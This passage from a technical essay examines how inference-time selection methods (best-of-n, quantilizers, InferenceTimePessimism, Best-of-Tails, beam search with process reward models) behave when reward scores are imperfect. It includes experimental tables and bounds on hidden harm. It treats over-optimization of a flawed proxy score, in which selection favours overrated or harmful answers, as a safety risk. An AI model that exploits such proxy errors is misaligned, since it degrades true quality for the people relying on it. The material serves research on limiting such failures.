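The last column is the average density ratio of the returned answers, which limits how wrong their scores can be on average. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of s on ordinary answers, the average error on selected answers is at most s times the square root of this ratio. With s = 0.1, the limit is 0.32 for the threshold rule and 0.26 for InferenceTimePessimism. For a given largest density ratio, a quantilizer has the highest expected score. If the average ratio is fixed instead, the best rule is one whose acceptance probability rises linearly. A threshold with an average ratio of 6.7 would have a mean quantile of only 0.925.

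The paper proves that, with the right β and enough draws, the rule's average quality is below that of the ideal distribution by at most a constant times s√C. In the worst case, no rule can improve this bound by more than a constant factor. Even with the best n, best-of-n can have a shortfall proportional to s^(2/3) instead of s. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 then leads to a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

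The right β is s/√C, the same as the best noise for PrivBoN, so the developer again needs to know s and C, which are both hard to know. A poor choice of β weakens the guarantee, but drawing more samples at a fixed β does not. Under the max rule, by contrast, n controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the score, so a developer can't increase one without the other.

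In the main experiment, Phi-3-Mini, a small model, answered school maths questions (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry (MMLU) and competition maths problems (MATH). Both rules could use up to 8,192 draws. Each cell gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for the max rule.

| Task | OASST reward model | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
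|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours it, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed n at 8,192 for the max rule. They suspect the gap is small because the tasks have only right and wrong answers. The ideal distribution then raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, and their theory predicts that the max rule is nearly optimal when n is well chosen. They expect larger differences when evaluators also judge the quality of the reasoning.

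### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The rules so far treat two answers with the same score alike. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too blunt, because a high score deserves less trust when the answer is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. They lower the score of such answers and then apply the max rule to

R − w‖P − T‖²

T is the list of numbers that an intermediate layer of the reward model produces for the prompt and answer. P is a smaller network's prediction of T. The researchers train this network in advance on ordinary answers from the base model, so it predicts well for familiar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones. Its squared error measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and w sets the size of the penalty. Training requires prompts and sampled answers but no human labels. The extra scoring takes about as much compute as running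 the reward model.

The idea reverses a reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding a system for reaching states it predicts badly. Yu and colleagues tested the idea with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tried it on two other sets of problems. The table gives accuracy with 512 draws.

| Test problems | Reward score alone | Penalty alone | Both |
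|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline seen with the max rule at large n. But choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model did nearly as well there, and did better than the penalty on the other two sets. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for avoiding unusual answers than for repairing a bad score. The method could also reject an answer that is unusual because it is exceptionally good.

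With 512 draws, the best accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0 per cent when the small network predicted the reward model's own features, but 74.9 per cent when it predicted the output of a random network. An answer's unfamiliarity to the reward model therefore seems to be a better warning that its score can't be trusted than unfamiliarity in general.

### The cost of weaker selection

A common objection to quantilizers and similar rules is that they give up too much performance, so developers won't use them. They do give up performance when the score is sound. In the earlier example with a rising calibration curve, accepting the top 10 per cent instead of the top 1 per cent reduced the gain in quality by about a third, from 2.67 to 1.76 standard deviations.

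Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found a similar drawback in practice. They compared several rules on maths, multiple-choice and general instructions with up to 1,024 draws. The max rule and soft best-of-n improved at first and then often declined. InferenceTimePessimism avoided the decline but stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough for further search to help.

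The best reply is that the extra performance comes with more exposure to whatever the score leaves out. Moving from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent raises the limit on hidden harm from 10 to 100 times the base model's. In the example, the stricter threshold has the better worst case only if an ordinary answer's average hidden harm is below about 0.01 standard deviations of quality. A developer who has checked the highest-scoring answers and found them good can reasonably use a strict threshold. Without that check, the gain a developer gives up by using a looser threshold may exist only in the proxy score. Commercial pressure remains, though, because customers see the performance at once and may not see the hidden harm for a long time.

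Hsu and colleagues try to reduce the loss by using cautious selection only on prompts that seem to need it. Their rule, Best-of-Tails, draws N answers, puts their scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks one with probability proportional to

[1 + (a − 1)λR]^(1/(a − 1))

As a approaches 1, this weight becomes exponential, as in soft best-of-n. At a = 2 it is linear, as in InferenceTimePessimism. With λ = 10, an answer scoring 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under exponential weights, but only 1.7 times as likely under linear ones.

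The system sets a for each prompt from the K highest scores, where K is about the square root of N. It compares each one's distance from the maximum possible score with that of the next score below the group:

κ = average of ln[(1 − R₍K+1₎)/(1 − R₍ᵢ₎)], for i = 1 to K

a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

If the top scores are close together, κ is small and the rule selects sharply. If they are far above the rest, κ is large and the rule selects more cautiously. For example, when the next score is 0.80 and κ₀ is 0.1, a is about 1.5 for top scores around 0.82 and nearly 2 for top scores around 0.98.

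The developer has to know the maximum score and choose λ and κ₀. In the experiments on questions with checkable answers, κ₀ was the median κ across prompts. In the curves that Hsu and colleagues report, Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline seen with the max rule. They warn that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 draws, which rules out most small searches.

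κ may also fail to identify the right prompts. It describes only the scores, and the top scores may be far above the rest even when the reward model is accurate, because a few answers are much better. Gui and colleagues looked for signs that a reward model needed less selection, and found that the spread of its highest scores predicted this no better than chance. Their test compared reward models across whole fields, whereas Best-of-Tails compares prompts, so it doesn't refute the method. With some labeled answers, though, a developer can check more directly whether to trust the top scores.

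## Selecting at every step of an answer

The rules described so far score only finished answers. A system can also score an answer while the base model is still writing it, and use its remaining draws to continue the openings that score well. In a maths solution, a step might be one paragraph of working. If the second paragraph contains a mistake, the system can drop that attempt without generating the rest.

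*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) describes two common ways to score a partial answer. A *process reward model* predicts whether each step is correct, while a *value model* estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer from the current point.

*Beam search* uses such scores to develop several partial answers at once:

1. Draw a set of first steps from the base model.
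2. Score the partial answers and keep the best few.
3. Draw several continuations of each one kept.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) drew four continuations of each partial answer, for at most 20 steps, with a blank line marking the end of each step. Beam search is the same as best-of-n when it draws only one continuation of each partial answer and discards none before the end.

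The threshold rule also has a step-by-step version:

1. Draw the next step and score the answer so far.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, keep the step. If not, discard it and draw another from the same point.
3. Continue until the answer is finished.

This version needs a cap on the draws at each step, because a bad opening may have no continuation that passes.

### How selection compounds

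Suppose an answer has k steps and each sampled step passes with probability q, whatever steps came before. Each step the system keeps is then 1/q times as likely as under the base model. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so every answer the system can return becomes (1/q)ᵏ times as likely. The KL divergence is the logarithm of that ratio, k ln(1/q). But the system draws only k/q steps on average, because it never redraws a step it has accepted.

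The table compares four rules that use the same number of step draws on a four-step answer.

| Rule | Average step draws | KL divergence (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 complete answers | 16 | 0.64 | 4 |
| Threshold at the top quarter of complete answers | 16 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Best of 4 at each step | 16 | 2.55 | 256 |
| Threshold at the top quarter at each step | 16 | 5.55 | 256 |

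Raising an answer's frequency by a factor of 256 with a threshold on complete answers would take 256 answers on average, or 1,024 step draws. The stepwise rules need only 16 step draws because they choose each part of the answer separately. The earlier limit, that selection can't raise an answer's frequency by a factor greater than the average number of draws, applies only to rules that return one of their own complete draws.

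Selecting at every step gives stronger selection for the same computation, which is valuable if the step scores are sound. Suppose an answer's quality is the sum of four independent step qualities, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores measure them perfectly. Accepting the top quarter of complete answers raises quality by 2.54 on average, while accepting the top quarter at each step raises it by 5.08. A threshold on complete answers would need about 280 step draws to match that. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, note that the advantage can grow exponentially with length, since a ratio of 2 at each step can compound to 2ᴴ over H steps.

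By the same arithmetic, a mild threshold applied at every step is much stricter than it looks. If half of the candidates pass at each of 20 steps, the system draws only 40 candidate steps on average, but the density ratio exceeds a million and the KL divergence is 13.9 nats.

A quantilizer's limit on hidden harm weakens in the same way. To keep the limit at 10 times the base model's harm over 20 steps, a developer would have to let 89 per cent of candidates pass at each step. This worst case applies to harm that depends on every step, such as a plan that is dangerous only when all its parts are in place. If a single destructive command causes the harm, and the base model is equally likely to write it after any opening, selection raises its frequency by a factor of at most 1/q, where q is the fraction of candidates that pass at each step.

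### Judging an unfinished answer

A step score can go wrong in all the ways that a score for a finished answer can, and it also depends on predicting text that hasn't been written yet. A good solution may begin with an odd substitution whose purpose becomes clear only three steps later. A system that discards this solution at the first step can't recover it later.

Small risks of this kind compound. If a good opening has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each cut, it has a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten cuts and a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) derives this effect for scores with normally distributed errors. It also shows why drawing more candidates at each step may not help. A good continuation is more likely to appear, but so is a bad one with a luckily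 high score. Keeping several partial answers offers some protection, because the search then fails only if that many bad ones outscore every good one.

Decisions to discard a partial answer are also least reliable early on. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) measured how well a process reward model's scores predicted whether the finished answer would be correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of an answer and about 0.37 ten steps earlier.

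Even a perfect value model can lead the system to discard the wrong opening. Suppose one opening always leads to an answer worth 0.6, while a second has a 30 per cent chance of leading to an answer worth 1 and otherwise leads to a worthless one. Their average values are 0.6 and 0.3, so a system that keeps only the opening with the higher average keeps the first. But if the system can draw five endings and recognise a good one, the second opening has an 83 per cent chance of giving it an answer worth 1.

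### Beam search against complete answers

Experiments so far don't show a consistent advantage for beam search over best-of-n. Joo and Klabjan compared them on four sets of maths problems with two small base models, using the same reward model and either 16 or 64 candidates at a time. Best-of-n was more accurate in nine of the sixteen comparisons, beam search in five, and they tied in two, though many of the differences were small. Much depended on the base model. Beam search was more accurate on all four sets with Phi-3.5-mini and 64 candidates, but in only one of eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

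In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) found that the quality of the step score mattered more than the width of the search. They ran beam search with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. At the widest setting, the system kept four of 16 candidate partial answers at each step. With a process reward model, this raised accuracy over a single unselected answer by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points. They then replaced the reward model with perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the base model, and favoured the answers with the lowest perplexity. Accuracy rose by 0.1 points for one base model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 for the others. The two losses could be partly chance, since the averages at the widest setting have standard errors of about three points. The experiment also did not include best-of-n,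 so some or all of the gain with the process reward model might have come from scoring complete answers.

Dalal and colleagues propose a formula for the largest useful number of candidates. If one candidate is right, the rest are equally wrong, the gap in quality is Δ and the scoring errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the number is

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

A gap of one standard deviation gives fewer than three candidates, a gap of 2.33 gives 16 and a gap of 3 gives 91, so a better score can quickly increase the room for search. The formula doesn't establish the researchers' suggestion that search does harm beyond that number. The number is roughly the point at which the best wrong candidate outscores the right one on average. In their model, choosing by score still beats choosing at random from the same candidates, however many there are. If choosing by perplexity does make answers worse,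 perplexity's errors must be more than independent noise of equal size. It may, for example, favour fluent mistakes.

Yu, Li and Wang measured a different outcome, *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one final answer is correct. They compared beam search with sampling the same number of complete answers at random. The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for one 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths. Positive figures favour beam search.

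| Difficulty of problem | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | Process reward model, 1 answer | Process reward model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

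Beam search with a single final answer helped most on problems of medium difficulty, as Charlie Snell and colleagues had also found in 2024. With 32 final answers, it did worse at every difficulty level, even though it drew eight candidates at each step for every answer it kept. The 32 answers may all have started from the same few opening steps, in which case they would all be wrong if those steps were wrong.

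To find out why searches failed, the researchers had the base model finish the partial answers from each step several times. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches with the value model, at least one candidate at some step could still have led to the correct answer, but the system discarded every such candidate. These results matter most where a proof checker or a set of tests can identify a correct answer at the end. A system that must choose one answer by score may not benefit from the extra coverage of random draws.

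### Keeping openings alive and going back

If bad cuts cause most failures, the system can rely less on the score when choosing which partial answers to keep. Yu and colleagues tried choosing them by weighted chance, as in soft best-of-n. At their weakest setting, a partial answer with the best possible score was only about 1.1 times as likely to be picked as one with the worst, so the choice was nearly random. This still kept a promising candidate more often than choosing by score did, by 1.6 points on school maths and 11.2 points on the hardest competition problems, a difficulty level the researchers had left out of the training data. They tested individual cuts rather than a whole search. Part of the benefit probably comes from variety, since eight random picks are less alike than the top eight.

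Joo and Klabjan's method looks for a set of partial answers with high scores, but subtracts a penalty if they are similar, because a reward model is likely to make the same mistake on similar text. On 500 competition maths problems, the method beat ordinary beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points, with almost no extra running time. It also matched or beat best-of-n in all sixteen comparisons.

Another remedy is to let the system delete a step it has already accepted. Rohatgi and colleagues show why this can be necessary even when the step scores are nearly right. Suppose every string of As and Bs is acceptable and should be equally likely, but the score for a partial answer is 10 per cent too high whenever its latest letter is an A. A system that picks each letter in proportion to the score writes an A about 52 per cent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters, a string of only As becomes 105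 times as likely as it should be.

Their method, VGB, treats writing as a random walk that can go forwards or backwards. At each point, the system weighs its possible moves as follows:

- The weight for adding a particular step is the base model's probability of writing it, multiplied by the value estimate for the longer answer.
- The weight for deleting the latest step is the value estimate for the current partial answer.

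If the estimates are exact, the average over the next steps equals the current estimate, so the system is equally likely to go back or continue. If the current estimate is 0.5 but the next steps average only 0.1, the system goes back 83 per cent of the time. It therefore tends to undo a step that looked good at first but has no good continuations.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB removes the accumulated error if the system can score finished answers exactly and its other estimates are off by at most a fixed factor. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. Without exact final scores, VGB still avoids the worst of the accumulation, but with a weaker guarantee. The tests were on simple tasks. When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct mix of lengths better than step-by-step selection without backtracking,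 but it did no better on the mix of data types. It generally needed more computation.

### When to stop searching at a step

The theory of search costs also applies to the steps within an answer. Cinquin and colleagues used Weitzman's rule to decide when to stop drawing candidates for each step. Their system then commits to the highest-scoring candidate and moves to the next step. It estimates the distribution of scores as it goes, much as BEACON does for complete answers.

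On 23 sets of maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, this rule averaged 70.5 per cent accuracy with a constant cost per draw and 71.4 per cent with a cost schedule that allowed more draws early in the search. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7 per cent, significantly better than both. Beam search scored up to 71.9 per cent. Monte Carlo tree search, which finishes trial answers from many points and uses their final scores to decide where to explore next, scored 71.2 per cent. Neither search method differed significantly from best-of-8, and both generated considerably more text.

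Weitzman's rule is good at finding high step scores, but in this experiment a high step score did not predict a correct answer well enough. A simpler search that always took the best of a fixed number did no better with 20 candidates at each step (71.2 per cent) than with six (71.6). The base model could often solve the problems, since at least one of its eight complete answers was correct 79.8 per cent of the time.

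Other methods apply a threshold to the search as a whole. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that adds up the rewards of all paths that lead to the same final answer and stops once the total for one answer reaches a threshold. A single overrated path is then less likely to end the search, but a mistake shared by many paths can still end it.

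The system in *Chopping Trees* (2025) abandons a path if its score falls below 80 per cent of the average so far. Once it has found five solutions, it starts a new attempt only from a partial answer that outscores the best of them. The standard therefore rises as the search finds better solutions, like Simon's aspiration level. However, this rule compares unfinished answers with finished ones, which is risky if the scores of unfinished answers are less reliable. The system in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) normally keeps exploring until its budget runs out, even after it finds a valid answer.

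### Dropping answers without replacing them

A system can save computation without compounding the selection if it starts n answers and drops weak ones along the way, but doesn't replace them with new continuations of the others. For example, if it starts 16 answers and drops half of those remaining after each quarter of the length, it generates as much text as 7.5 complete answers, 53 per cent less than finishing all 16. The answer it returns is still one of 16 ordinary draws from the base model, so no answer becomes more than 16 times as likely, however many cuts there are. The system can still lose good answers with weak openings, but it can't copy an overrated opening into several answers, as beam search does.

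*Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses no reward model and drops all but one answer soon after the answers begin to differ. Once every answer differs from every other, the system generates about 20 more tokens of each. At each token, it compares the base model's internal representations of the answers and notes which answer is most like the rest. It then finishes the answer that was most like the rest at the most tokens. With ten or more answers, this cut peak memory use, excluding the memory for the model itself, by over 90 per cent and roughly halved the waiting time. The researchers report accuracy similar to that of best-of-n. The method avoids the errors of a reward model, but because it favours typical openings, it will tend to drop a correct answer that starts in an unusual way.
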